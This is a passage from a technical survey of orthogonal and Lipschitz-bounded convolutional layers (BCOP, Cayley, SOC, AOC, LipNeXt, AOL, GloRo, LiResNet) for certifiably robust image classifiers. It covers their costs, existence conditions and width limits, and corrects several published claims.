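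The computation BCOP needs during training depends on the number of channels and the kernel size but not on the size of the image. After training, the network stores an ordinary $k\times k$ kernel and runs as fast as an ordinary convolution. BCOP's main limitation is expressiveness. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* notes that BCOP has too few parameters to produce every orthogonal convolution of its size.

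### Orthogonalizing each frequency

Trockman and Kolter instead apply the Cayley transform at every frequency. Their layer takes these steps:

1. Pad the kernel with zeros to the size of the image and compute the Fourier transforms of the kernel and the input.
2. At each frequency, form $A=\hat V-\hat V^*$ from the kernel's matrix $\hat V$.
3. Multiply the input's amplitudes by $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$.
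4. Apply the inverse Fourier transform.

The output is real although the intermediate values are complex, because the matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates of each other for a real kernel, and the Cayley transform preserves this relation.

The inversion takes the most computation. A layer with $c$ input and $c$ output channels needs one $c\times c$ inverse per frequency, so the number of operations is proportional to $n^2c^3$. A 32×32 image has 1,024 frequencies, while a 224×224 image, the usual size for ImageNet, has 50,176.

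LOT and the block reflector layer (BRO) follow the same scheme with other maps. For LOT, Xu and colleagues compute the polar factor $(\hat V\hat V^*)^{-1/2}\hat V$ at each frequency by Newton's iteration, which takes considerable time and memory during training and is sometimes unstable with 32-bit numbers. For BRO, Lai and colleagues use $I-2\hat V(\hat V^*\hat V)^{-1}\hat V^*$, where $\hat V$ has $r<c$ columns. This needs no iteration and inverts only $r\times r$ matrices, but it has the block reflector's restricted range.

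None of these layers yields a small kernel for the finished network to store. For small $A$, the inverse in the Cayley transform equals $I-A+A^2-A^3+\cdots$, and each higher power of $A$ reaches farther across the image, so the orthogonal kernel generally covers the whole image even when the trained one is 3×3. The network can store the final matrices for all frequencies, but they take as much space as a kernel the size of the image, which for a 32×32 image is about 114 times the space of a 3×3 kernel. Each layer still has to transform its input to frequencies and back at inference. Hu and colleagues add that complex arithmetic prevents BRO networks from fully using hardware designed for low-precision numbers.

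Circular padding also mixes features from opposite edges of an image. To reduce this, LOT and BRO zero-pad the input before the convolution and crop the output to the original size afterwards. The layer remains 1-Lipschitz, but cropping discards whatever the convolution moved into the margin, and Lai and colleagues observed a small drop in norm as a result.

### SOC: a series of convolutions

Singla and Feizi introduced skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021). It uses the matrix exponential, which requires only repeated multiplication and therefore needs no Fourier transform. A trained kernel $V$ gives a skew-symmetric convolution $A=V-V^\top$, where transposing a convolution means swapping its input and output channels and reversing its kernel in both directions. The layer then applies the exponential series to the input $x$:

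$$\exp(A)x\approx x+Ax+\tfrac12A(Ax)+\tfrac16A(A(Ax))+\cdots$$

Every term after the first takes one more ordinary convolution, and the layer stops after a fixed number of them.

Stopping the series after the $A^m$ term leaves an error of at most $\|A\|^{m+1}/(m+1)!$. With $m=5$, this is 0.0014 if $\|A\|=1$ but about 1 if $\|A\|=3$, so SOC has to rescale the kernel to keep $\|A\|$ small. Xu and colleagues object that this rescaling biases the layer towards the identity. For instance, if $\|A\|\le1$, the layer can rotate the amplitudes at each frequency by at most one radian, about 57°.

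A network can store the exponentiated kernel, because a finite sum of powers of a convolution is a convolution with a larger kernel. Brau and colleagues say it can't, but that is true only of the original implementation, which computes the series afresh for each input. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers that computes this kernel once per weight update and stores it. The library also uses a different bound on the norm, so it can stop the series after three or four steps instead of the original six.

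Storing the kernel saves memory in training but can increase the number of multiplications. The sixth power of a 3×3 kernel is a 13×13 kernel with 169 weights for each pair of channels, whereas six successive 3×3 convolutions use 54. With three steps, the counts are 49 and 27.

### AOC: stride, groups, dilation and transposition

Image networks often lower the resolution by using a convolution with stride $s$, which moves the window $s$ pixels at a time. Methods that need an invertible convolution can't do this directly, so they first rearrange each $s\times s$ block of pixels into $s^2$ separate channels and then apply a convolution without stride. The rearrangement is exactly orthogonal, but the matrices to be orthogonalized can become $s^2$ times larger in each dimension. If computing time grows with the cube of the dimension, orthogonalization takes 64 times as long with a stride of 2.

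Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) avoids the rearrangement by using RKO in the one case where it is exact. When the stride equals the kernel width, the windows don't overlap. After a reordering of the pixels, the matrix of the convolution consists of copies of the reshaped kernel along its diagonal, so it is orthogonal whenever the reshaped kernel is. AOC composes such a kernel with a BCOP kernel:

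$$K_{\text{AOC}}=K_{\text{RKO}}\circledast K_{\text{BCOP}},$$

where $\circledast$ denotes the kernel of the combined convolution. The RKO kernel has width and stride $s$, and the BCOP kernel has width $k+1-s$ and no stride. For a 3×3 convolution with stride 2, both are 2×2. The designer must choose the number of channels between them so that both are row-orthonormal or both column-orthonormal, because a mixture is generally neither.

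Grouped, dilated and transposed convolutions can also be made orthogonal because of how their matrices are structured. A grouped convolution divides the channels into sets that don't interact, which makes its matrix block diagonal, so it is orthogonal exactly when each group is. A dilated convolution spaces the kernel's entries apart, so it acts separately on interleaved grids of pixels and stays orthogonal if the circular padding is adjusted to match. A transposed convolution, which networks use to raise the resolution, applies the transposed matrix, so a row-orthonormal layer becomes column-orthonormal and vice versa.

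AOC also computes the composed kernel faster than the original BCOP code, which used nested loops. AOC computes each composition as one standard convolution and combines the components in pairs, in parallel. It is the default convolution in the Orthogonium library.

| Layer | What the finished network stores | Work per input at inference |
|---|---|---|
| BCOP, AOC | A $k\times k$ kernel | One ordinary convolution |
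| Cayley, LOT, BRO | One matrix per frequency | Fourier transform, one matrix product per frequency, inverse transform |
| SOC, original | The small skew-symmetric kernel | One convolution per step of the series |
| SOC in Orthogonium | One enlarged kernel | One larger convolution |

The AOC paper measured the speed of several of these layers in ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, with 224×224 images in batches of 128. Compared with ordinary convolutions, a training step took 1.75 times as long with AOC, 2.85 with BCOP, 4.27 with Cayley and 4.86 with SOC. At inference the ratios were 1.06, 1.25, 4.94 and 8.55. AOC's training ratio fell to 1.13 with batches of 512, because the network builds each kernel only once per batch. (Boissin and colleagues report that figure for batches of 256, where the AOC paper has 1.25.)

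These measurements come from AOC's developers and use large images, which favour methods whose computation doesn't depend on image size. Trockman and Kolter found their Cayley layer faster than BCOP in most of the practical settings they considered. The two findings are compatible because the Cayley layer's computation grows with image area and AOC's developers also rewrote the BCOP code.

### When does an orthogonal convolution exist?

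Some combinations of channels, kernel width, stride and padding allow no orthogonal convolution at all, whatever the method. Achour and colleagues worked out which. Let the layer have $C$ input channels, $M$ output channels, a $k\times k$ kernel and stride $S$. With circular padding and an image at least as wide as the kernel, the conditions are as follows:

- If $M\le CS^2$, so that the outputs don't outnumber the inputs, a row-orthonormal convolution exists exactly when $M\le Ck^2$.
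- If $M\ge CS^2$, a column-orthonormal convolution exists exactly when $S\le k$.

The conditions are necessary. In the row-orthonormal case, the $M$ filters at one position must be perpendicular, and each has only $Ck^2$ entries, so there can be at most $Ck^2$ of them. In the column-orthonormal case, a stride larger than the kernel would skip some pixels, so their columns in the matrix would be zero.

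Most layers in common use meet these conditions. An exception is the 1×1 convolution with stride 2 that residual networks often use to double the number of channels on the path that bypasses a block. Here $M=2C$ is below $CS^2=4C$ but above $Ck^2=C$, so no orthogonal version exists. With $M=C$, a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 can be row-orthonormal, because it can copy every second pixel in each direction and discard the rest. The AOC paper therefore overstates the restriction when it says, citing Achour and colleagues, that no orthogonal kernel exists whenever the stride exceeds the kernel width.

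Padding is more restrictive. Most convolutional networks add a border of zeros so that the output has the same size as the input. Achour and colleagues proved that a stride-1 convolution with this padding is orthogonal only if its kernel is zero everywhere except at the centre, which makes it a 1×1 convolution. In the row-orthonormal case, the complete filter must have length 1 in the interior of the image. At the left edge, the part of the filter that covers the border has no effect, so the rest must also have length 1 by itself. The entries to the left of the centre must therefore be zero. The same argument at the other three edges eliminates all the other entries except the centre.

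Without padding, the output is smaller than the input, and no column-orthonormal convolution exists for kernels of width $k > 1$ if the image is at least $2k-1$ pixels wide. Row-orthonormal convolutions are still possible, because leaving out the padding only removes rows from the matrix of the circular convolution, and the remaining rows are still orthonormal. A network can therefore satisfy the strict GNP condition without circular padding if the image shrinks at each layer.

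### One channel allows only shifts

A theorem in *LipNeXt* states that a single-channel convolution with circular padding and stride 1 preserves the norm of every image if and only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. The theorem also applies to depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately.

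As printed, the theorem is false, because it sets no minimum image size. On a circle of length 4, the kernel

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,-1)$$

has the factors $1,-i,1,i$ at the four frequencies. All have modulus 1, so the convolution preserves every norm although its kernel has four nonzero entries. The published proof shows that the squares of the entries must add up to 1 and that their sum must be 1 or −1. This kernel meets both conditions. The proof then assumes without justification that an inequality holds with equality, which would force all nonzero entries to be equal.

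The theorem holds if the image is at least $2k-1$ pixels wide and high for a $k\times k$ kernel. For the kernel in the counterexample, this would require a circle of length 7. The proof uses the perpendicularity condition. Suppose the first and last nonzero entries of the kernel, read row by row, are $a$ and $b$, at different positions. A copy of the kernel can then be shifted so that its first nonzero entry lies on the original's last. No other nonzero entries overlap, because the image is large enough to prevent the copies from also overlapping by wrapping around it. The inner product of the two copies is therefore $ab$, which isn't zero, and this violates the perpendicularity condition. So the kernel can have only one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1 to preserve the norm.

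BCOP needs at least two channels per group because, by the theorem, the only thing to learn with one channel is a shift. Boissin and colleagues recommend SOC for depthwise convolutions and list it as exact. The full exponential of a one-channel skew-symmetric kernel is orthogonal, but it generally covers the whole image. Truncating the series gives a kernel of finite width with several nonzero entries, which can only be approximately orthogonal on a sufficiently large image.

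### LipNeXt: shifts between channel mixings

If each channel can only shift, all other learning must happen in the mixing of channels. LipNeXt is built on this division. Each block first adds a learned value $p$ to every pixel position, then computes

$$Y=R^\top\mathcal S\big(R(X+p)\big),\qquad Z=\sigma(MY+b).$$

$R$ and $M$ are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, $\mathcal S$ is the shift, and $\sigma$ is the β-Abs activation. The shift moves a different sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the remaining three quarters in place. It has no weights and requires no arithmetic. Information spreads one pixel further with each block, as in a stack of 3×3 convolutions. Without the shift, $R^\top$ would undo $R$ and the first step would leave its input unchanged.

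Mathematically, $R^\top\mathcal S R$ is an orthogonal convolution, although Hu and colleagues describe the architecture as convolution-free, which is accurate for the way it computes. For each of the five movements $t$, including staying in place, let $E_t$ be the diagonal matrix that selects the channels with that movement. The matrices $P_t=R^\top E_tR$ are projectors that add up to the identity, and together they form a 3×3 kernel with nonzero weights at the centre and its four neighbours. BCOP's two-pixel component has the same structure with two movements instead of five. In both methods the designer fixes the ranks of the projectors in advance.

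LipNeXt can be trained with the optimizer from the previous section because it learns only square orthogonal matrices and never assembles a kernel. Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update that acts on a $k\times k$ kernel and keeps the convolution 1-Lipschitz.

The learned values $p$ give the network information about position, which circular shifts do not. Without them, every layer would treat all positions alike, and after the final pooling over the image the network would give the same scores to a picture and to any circularly shifted copy of it. Zero padding supplies some information about position, but it breaks norm preservation. On CIFAR-10, circular padding had slightly lower certified robust accuracy than zero padding when the network had no learned position values (72.1% against 72.4%), and slightly higher when it had them (73.2% against 72.6%). The amount of shifting had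 a larger effect. Certified accuracy was 53.6% with no shifts and 67.4% when every channel moved. Hu and colleagues suggest that moving every channel leaves none to record where a feature originally was.

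## How do orthogonal networks change width in practice?

For an image layer, the gradient norm preserving (GNP) condition limits the total number of values (channels × height × width). A stride-1 convolution with circular padding keeps the height and width, so it can't add channels. A layer that halves both can output up to four times as many channels as it receives. A CIFAR-10 image starts with 3 channels at 32×32, or 3,072 values, so a strictly GNP network can have at most 12 channels at 16×16, 48 at 8×8 and 192 at 4×4. Most published orthogonal networks exceed this limit in their first layer.

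### Invertible downsampling

The rearrangement of pixels into channels from the previous section is known as invertible downsampling. With a stride of 2, it turns each 2×2 patch of a channel into one position with four channels:

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}\;\mapsto\;(a,b,c,d).$$

The operation that software libraries call PixelUnshuffle turns an input with $C$ channels at $H\times W$ into one with $4C$ channels at $H/2\times W/2$. It only reorders values, so it preserves the norm of every signal and every gradient.

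Li and colleagues use this step in place of strided convolutions and pooling. Trockman and Kolter use it to emulate stride in one of their networks. Because each new position covers a 2×2 patch of the old image, they halve the kernel width, rounding down. They could also have applied the Cayley transform to a stride-2 convolution with four times as many output channels, but found this computationally inefficient.

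Invertible downsampling keeps the number of values constant. Designers usually want more values than that near the input and far fewer near the output, so they combine it with layers that change the total.

### One image through LipConvnet-5

LipConvnet, the architecture from *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, is a typical example. Its smallest version has five convolutions that each halve the height and width, followed by a fully connected layer. The last column of the table gives the maximum number of channels a strictly GNP network could have at the same resolution.

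| Output of | Channels × height × width | Values | Strict GNP maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 × 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 3 channels |
| Convolution 1 | 64 × 16 × 16 | 16,384 | 12 channels |
| Convolution 2 | 128 × 8 × 8 | 8,192 | 48 channels |
| Convolution 3 | 256 × 4 × 4 | 4,096 | 192 channels |
| Convolution 4 | 512 × 2 × 2 | 2,048 | 768 channels |
| Convolution 5 | 1,024 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 3,072 channels |
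| Fully connected layer | 10 scores | 10 | |

The number of values rises by a factor of 5.3 in the first convolution and falls at every later layer, so only the first convolution violates the strict condition. Deeper versions of LipConvnet insert stride-1 convolutions before each downsampling, so their first layer goes from 3 to 32 channels at full resolution. This gives 32,768 values, more than ten times as many as in the image.

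If the gradients that reach the first layer pointed in random directions, the $N/M$ formula would apply. On average, the layer would keep 3/16 of their squared norm in LipConvnet-5 and 3/32 in the deeper versions, or about 43% and 31% of the norm itself.

### Padding and truncation

The maps that make a convolution orthogonal mostly produce square layers, with as many output channels as input channels. Each method has its own rule for layers where the two numbers differ.

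SOC builds a square layer with the larger of the input and output channel counts. To reduce the width, it keeps only the first output channels of this layer. To increase the width, it pads the input with channels of zeros before applying the layer. In LipConvnet-5, the first layer rearranges the image into 12 channels, adds 52 channels of zeros and applies a square layer with 64 channels.

Trockman and Kolter pad the weight matrix instead of the input. To widen, they add columns of zeros to make the matrix square, apply the Cayley transform and keep only the columns that belong to real input channels. If $U$ is the square top part of the trained matrix and $B$ is the rest, the result is

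$$W=\begin{pmatrix}(I-S)(I+S)^{-1}\\-2B(I+S)^{-1}\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=U-U^\top+B^\top B,$$

with conjugate transposes when the matrices are complex. For one input, two outputs and $B=1/2$, this gives $S=1/4$ and $W=(0.6,\,-0.8)^\top$, a column of length 1. To narrow, they transpose the result of the same calculation.

BCOP's two-pixel components all act on the input channels, and the orthogonal matrix in its 1×1 component then changes the number of channels. Li and colleagues' published algorithm assumes at least as many input channels as output channels. Using a tall matrix in the 1×1 component would give a column-orthonormal convolution, because all the other components are square and orthogonal.

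Zero-padding may look like a way around the width limit, since the only layer with trained weights is square. But the padding is a layer too. Its matrix and the two relevant products are

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}I\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad E^\top E=I,\qquad EE^\top=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero-padding matrix $E$ is column-orthonormal but not row-orthonormal. In the backward pass, $E^\top$ removes the gradient components for the zero channels. If a layer pads one channel to two and the gradient at the padded pair is $(3,4)$, only the 3 remains, so the gradient norm drops from 5 to 3.

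Putting a square orthogonal matrix $Q$ after the padding gives $W=QE$, the first columns of $Q$. Trockman and Kolter's method also computes this matrix, so SOC and Cayley layers widen in the same way. As matrices, all column-orthonormal layers have this form, because perpendicular unit columns can always be completed to a square orthogonal matrix. Copying each channel and dividing by $\sqrt2$ doesn't help either, since opposite gradients on the two copies cancel.

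### Why Trockman and Kolter can accept widening layers

Padding and truncation never increase the distance between two inputs, so a Lipschitz bound of 1 is valid whether a layer widens or narrows. The certificate requires only this contraction property, for which Brau and colleagues cite Trockman and Kolter.

Trockman and Kolter passed random inputs through Cayley layers from a trained ResNet9 and measured $\|Wx\|/\|x\|$, which they describe as the extent to which a layer preserves the gradient norm. The ratio was between 0.99999 and 1.00001 for layers that kept or raised the number of channels. Their description is correct for square layers, but for a widening layer the ratio shows only that signals keep their length. The layer $(0.6,-0.8)^\top$ from the example above has a ratio of exactly 1 for every input, but it sends the gradient $(0.8,0.6)$ to zero. For a narrowing layer, the ratio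 is below 1 even though every gradient keeps its norm.

Widening thus leaves the certificate valid but can still cost slope and training signal, depending on which gradients the layers above send back.

### What narrowing discards

Truncating the output of a square orthogonal layer $Q$ gives the matrix $E^\top Q$, where $E^\top$ selects the entries to keep. The backward pass fills the dropped entries of the gradient with zeros and applies $Q^\top$, which preserves the gradient's norm. The forward pass, however, deletes part of the signal. In LipConvnet, each stride-2 convolution after the first rearranges $c$ channels into $4c$ and keeps $2c$ outputs, so it drops half of the values.

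A classifier has to discard most of its input, since it reduces thousands of numbers to a few scores. If two images of different classes differ only along discarded directions, no later layer can separate them. Training can reduce this risk by rotating the useful directions into the entries that remain. Pooling leaves less to training because the designer fixes in advance what it discards. Trockman and Kolter halved the kernel size of the last pooling layer in their residual networks and added a fully connected layer, and measured higher local Lipschitz constants as a result.

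Hu and colleagues keep the width constant in the main part of LipNeXt, where every weight matrix is square because the optimizer requires it. The linear layers in a stack of 32 blocks therefore preserve norms in both the forward and backward passes. The width changes before and after the stack.

At the end, LipNeXt replaces each channel with its Euclidean norm over all positions. This preserves the length of the whole signal, because the squares of the pooled values add up to the squared length of the input. It doesn't preserve distances, because it discards the signs of the values and their positions in the image. For example, channels with values $(3,0,0,4)$ and $(0,4,3,0)$ both become 5, although they are about 7.1 apart.

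LipNeXt uses square matrices, but the limit still applies at the start of the network. Its smaller CIFAR-10 model has 1,024 channels, and the shifts in its blocks need at least a 2×2 grid to move values both horizontally and vertically. That makes at least 4,096 values, while the image has only 3,072, so some step before the blocks must widen the signal.

### Does the limit harm real networks?

The most direct measurements come from Brau and colleagues, whose unitary-gradient network stays within the limit. Its convolutional blocks always hold 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image, with 3 channels at 32×32, 12 at 16×16 and so on. Brau and colleagues compared its ordinary accuracy with that of three earlier 1-Lipschitz networks that don't stay within the limit.

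| Network | Accuracy, normalized inputs | Accuracy, raw inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LargeConvNet | 79.0% | 72.2% |
| ResNet9 | 78.7% | 66.4% |
| LipConvnet-5 | 78.0% | 68.8% |
| Strictly GNP network, best variant | 72.7% | 70.6% |

With normalized inputs, the strictly GNP network is more than five points behind all three, but with raw inputs it is second. The networks also differ in depth, final layer and training procedure, so neither result isolates the effect of width.

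Brau and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the network shape that the limit imposes. The blocks with many channels come last, where few positions remain and a convolution has little spatial structure to use. They tested this by enlarging the images from 32×32 to 256×256, which adds no information but raises the limit from 3,072 values to 196,608. With raw inputs, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 78.5%.

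A looser Lipschitz bound could also explain that gain. Copying each pixel into an 8×8 block multiplies the distance between any two images by 8, and smoother ways of enlarging an image have a similar effect. A network that is 1-Lipschitz on the enlarged image can therefore have a Lipschitz constant of about 8 with respect to the original. A looser bound makes high accuracy easier to reach. When Trockman and Kolter tightened the bound on a Cayley network from 1 to 0.85, its accuracy fell from 75.33% to 74.35%. The enlargement experiment changes both the width limit and the effective bound, so it can't show how much each contributes to the gain.

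Other experiments show that extra width helps networks that already exceed the limit. When Trockman and Kolter tripled the width of a Cayley network and enlarged its kernels to 5×5, certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius 36/255 rose from 59.16% to 61.13%. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues increased LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels at a fixed depth of 32, and CRA at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. The wider model also has about 16 times as many weights, and some of the gain comes from size alone. With the number of parameters held at about one billion, 32 layers of width 4,096 did better than 8 layers of width 8,192, which reached 28.6%.

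The harm from widening layers is harder to measure. Trockman and Kolter estimated a local Lipschitz constant of 0.74 for a Cayley network with a bound of 1. Its convolutions, activations and downsampling steps preserve the gradient norm except where a layer widens, so widening layers probably explain part of the shortfall. The true loss may be smaller than the estimate suggests, because the search may miss the steepest direction and it measures slopes over a short distance, along which the gradient can change direction.

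Orthogonality can also reduce accuracy where the width limit has no effect. The last layer of a CIFAR-100 classifier narrows to 100 scores, so a row-orthonormal matrix in that layer must have 100 perpendicular rows. Training then can't freely adjust the row for one class without moving the others. Singla and colleagues kept the rows at length 1 but let their directions vary, and the certificate used the actual distance between two rows instead of $\sqrt2$, the distance between orthonormal rows. For LipConvnet-15, this raised CRA at radius 36/255 by 4.71 percentage points. An accuracy gap between a strictly GNP network and other networks may therefore come from orthogonality in the narrowing layers as well as from the width limit.

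None of these experiments changes the width limit alone. LipConvnet-5 would allow a more direct test. With 12, 48 and 192 channels in its first three convolutions instead of 64, 128 and 256, it would satisfy the strict condition at every layer, and the rest of the architecture could stay the same. The narrower layers would have fewer weights, so a fair comparison would also need a widening network with a similar number of parameters.

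## How can rescaling bound a layer without making it orthogonal?

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz whenever no singular value of its weight matrix exceeds 1. Orthogonal matrices have every singular value equal to 1, but the bound also holds when some are smaller. A matrix and its transpose have the same largest singular value, so the condition does not restrict the layer's shape. Dividing any matrix by a large enough number makes it satisfy the condition.

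The rescaling has to be part of training. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, point out that rescaling a network only after training gives poor results, because its outputs shrink by the product of all the layers' scale factors. Rescaling the weights in every training step instead lets gradient descent find weights that give large margins after rescaling.

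### Spectral normalization

The simplest method divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) estimates this value by power iteration, which starts from a random vector $u$ and repeats

$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|}.$$

The estimate is $u^\top Wv$. Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the most stretched direction soon dominates. The matrix $A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ from the Björck example has singular values 1.618 and 0.618, so each round shrinks the component along the less stretched direction by a factor of about 6.9 relative to the other.

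For a convolution, *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) alternates the convolution with its transpose, which avoids building the full matrix. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so implementations usually keep the vector and continue from it. Prach (2025), in *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, says that a single round per training step seems to be enough in practice. (An unfinished iteration underestimates the norm, so a certificate needs more rounds after training.)

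Dividing a weight matrix by one number leaves the ratios between its singular values unchanged. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, dividing by 10 gives 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and a gradient along the second direction loses 90% of its length. For a large square matrix with independent random entries, the root-mean-square singular value is half the largest. After normalization, a gradient in a random direction therefore keeps about half its length per layer, and about 0.1% after ten such layers.

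### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer gives each column its own scale factor. Let $G=A^\top A$, whose entry $G_{ij}$ is the inner product of columns $i$ and $j$ of the trained matrix $A$. The layer adds up the absolute values in each row of $G$ and divides column $i$ by the square root of the $i$-th sum:

$$s_i=\sum_j|G_{ij}|,\qquad W=AS^{-1/2},$$

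where $S$ is the diagonal matrix of the $s_i$. A column of zeros stays zero. This takes one matrix product and no iteration. (*LipNeXt* prints the formula without the square root, which would turn $0.1\,I$ into $10\,I$.)

The proof that $W$ is 1-Lipschitz rests on the matrix $S-G$. Its $i$-th diagonal entry is $s_i-G_{ii}$, which equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Such a matrix is called diagonally dominant, and a symmetric diagonally dominant matrix with no negative diagonal entries never gives a negative value of $x^\top(S-G)x$. Here this is visible directly, because the expression is a sum of squares:

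$$x^\top(S-G)x=\sum_{i<j}|G_{ij}|\,\big(x_i-\operatorname{sign}(G_{ij})\,x_j\big)^2\;\ge\;0.$$

So $\|Ax\|^2=x^\top Gx\le x^\top Sx$ for every $x$. Substituting $x=S^{-1/2}v$ gives $\|Wv\|^2\le\|v\|^2$.

The layer preserves the length of every $x$ only if the sum of squares is always zero. This requires every $G_{ij}$ with $i\ne j$ to be zero, which means that all the columns of $A$ are perpendicular. AOL then only rescales each column to length 1, so $W$ is column-orthonormal. If any two columns are not perpendicular, $W$ shortens some vectors.

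For the example matrix,

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad s=(2,3),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1/\sqrt2&1/\sqrt3\\0&1/\sqrt3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared singular values of $W$ add up to $1/2+2/3=7/6$ and multiply to $1/6$, so they are 1 and 1/6. The table compares this result with those from the other two ways of treating the same matrix. The last column gives the average for gradients in random directions.

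| Method | Resulting matrix | Singular values | Squared gradient norm kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | $\begin{pmatrix}0.618&0.618\\0&0.618\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 0.382 | 57% |
| AOL | $\begin{pmatrix}0.707&0.577\\0&0.577\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 0.408 | 58% |
| Orthogonalization (polar factor) | $\begin{pmatrix}0.894&0.447\\-0.447&0.894\end{pmatrix}$ | 1 and 1 | 100% |

AOL is barely better than spectral normalization here, and on a large random matrix it is much worse. Two random columns overlap only slightly, but each column overlaps with hundreds of others, and $s_i$ is the sum of the absolute values of these overlaps. For a $d\times d$ matrix with independent normally distributed entries, AOL keeps on average about $1/(1+0.8\sqrt d)$ of a gradient's squared norm. With $d=1024$ that is 4%, compared with 25% for spectral normalization. The largest singular value after rescaling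 is only about 0.39, so the layer's maximum slope is also far below the one the certificate assumes. The starting weights therefore matter. Prach and Lampert initialize layers with equal input and output sizes to the identity and other layers with random orthogonal columns, so that at first the rescaling does not reduce the gradient norm.

AOL is poorly suited to narrowing layers because a matrix with more columns than rows can't have perpendicular columns unless some are zero. For example, three columns of length 1 in the plane, 120° apart, form a matrix that would become row-orthonormal, and so gradient norm preserving (GNP), if divided by $\sqrt{1.5}$. AOL divides it by $\sqrt2$ instead, which leaves both singular values at 0.866. Applying AOL to the rows, using $AA^\top$, gives the row-orthonormal matrix in this case. Prach and Lampert's main architecture avoids the problem by using square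 layers and then dropping channels.

### AOL for convolutions

For a convolution, $G$ contains the overlaps between shifted copies of the kernel. With $K_{m,c,j}$ again denoting the weight from input channel $c$ to output channel $m$ at position $j$, AOL multiplies input channel $c$ by

$$d_c=\Bigg(\sum_a\sum_t\Big|\sum_m\sum_jK_{m,a,j}\,K_{m,c,j+t}\Big|\Bigg)^{-1/2}.$$

The sum covers every input channel $a$ and every shift $t$ at which two copies of the kernel overlap, which means 25 shifts for a 3×3 kernel. The computation doesn't depend on the size of the image. For the one-channel kernel $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the overlaps at shifts −1, 0 and 1 are 1/2, 1 and 1/2. They add up to 2, so AOL returns the kernel $(1/2,1/2)$. Convolution with this kernel has norm 1 but still maps the alternating signal to zero.

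The formula holds for both zero padding and circular padding. Prach and Lampert first prove it for an image with the widest useful border of zeros. A convolution with less padding gives a cropped version of the same output, and cropping can't increase distances. Orthogonal convolutions, by contrast, can't use ordinary zero padding unless they are effectively 1×1. After training, the factors $d_c$ are multiplied into the kernel, and the layer runs as an ordinary convolution.

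### GloRo: the bound as part of the loss

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, don't fix any layer's norm. Their GloRo networks estimate every norm by power iteration and multiply the results. Let $K$ be the product for all layers except the last, and let $w_i$ be the last layer's weights for class $i$. If the network predicts class $j$, the gap between $j$ and a rival $i$ can change at a rate of at most $\|w_j-w_i\|K$. GloRo adds one more output to the class scores,

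$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne j}\big(f_i(x)+\epsilon\,\|w_j-w_i\|\,K\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the radius to certify. If this output is the highest, the network reports that it cannot certify the input.

This example uses the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 from the first section, with $\epsilon=0.4$ and $\|w_j-w_i\|=\sqrt2$. If $K=1$, the extra output is $1.4+0.566=1.966$, and the network certifies the first class. If $K=1.5$, it is 2.249, which exceeds 2.1, so the certificate fails.

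Training treats the extra output as a class that is never correct. Raising a layer's norm raises $f_\bot$, which increases the loss unless the margin grows enough to compensate. Training therefore increases a layer's norm only where this helps separate the classes.

With ReLU or MaxMin, GloRo can represent exactly the same certified classifiers as spectral normalization. Multiplying the input of either activation by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Dividing every layer but the last by its norm, and adjusting the biases to match, therefore divides all the scores by $K$ and leaves every prediction and certified radius unchanged. The two methods differ in training because a GloRo layer may have a norm above 1, so it can amplify a gradient that another layer has shrunk. This helps the optimizer but doesn't tighten the certificate.

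For a CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 15.8 and a lower bound of 11.0 on the Lipschitz constant, so the upper bound overestimates the constant by at most 44%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the two bounds were 12.5 and 5.9. The slopes they found near individual CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.7, less than a quarter of the bound the certificate uses. Trockman and Kolter's orthogonal network reached 0.74 of its bound by a similar measure, although both figures are rough estimates.

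A gap between local and global Lipschitz constants isn't inevitable. Leino and colleagues proved that if a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of points, another classifier can certify the same points with its global constant. They caution that training may not produce that classifier.

### LiResNet: a shortcut that keeps the bound tight

Residual blocks help to train deep networks but loosen the product bound. If a block computes $x+g(x)$ and $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K_g$, the simple bound for the block is $1+K_g$. This bound is exact only if a change in $x$ can change $g(x)$ in the same direction. For $g(x)=-x/2$, the bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5.

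Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, solve this by making $g$ a single convolution and placing the activation after the block. The block is then itself a convolution, whose kernel is the trained kernel with 1 added at the centre of each filter that maps a channel to itself. Power iteration on this kernel finds the norm of the whole block. If the trained convolution is skew-symmetric with norm 0.5, for example, the block's norm is $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx1.118$, instead of the bound of $1+0.5=1.5$. Over twelve blocks, the product is 3.8 instead of 130.

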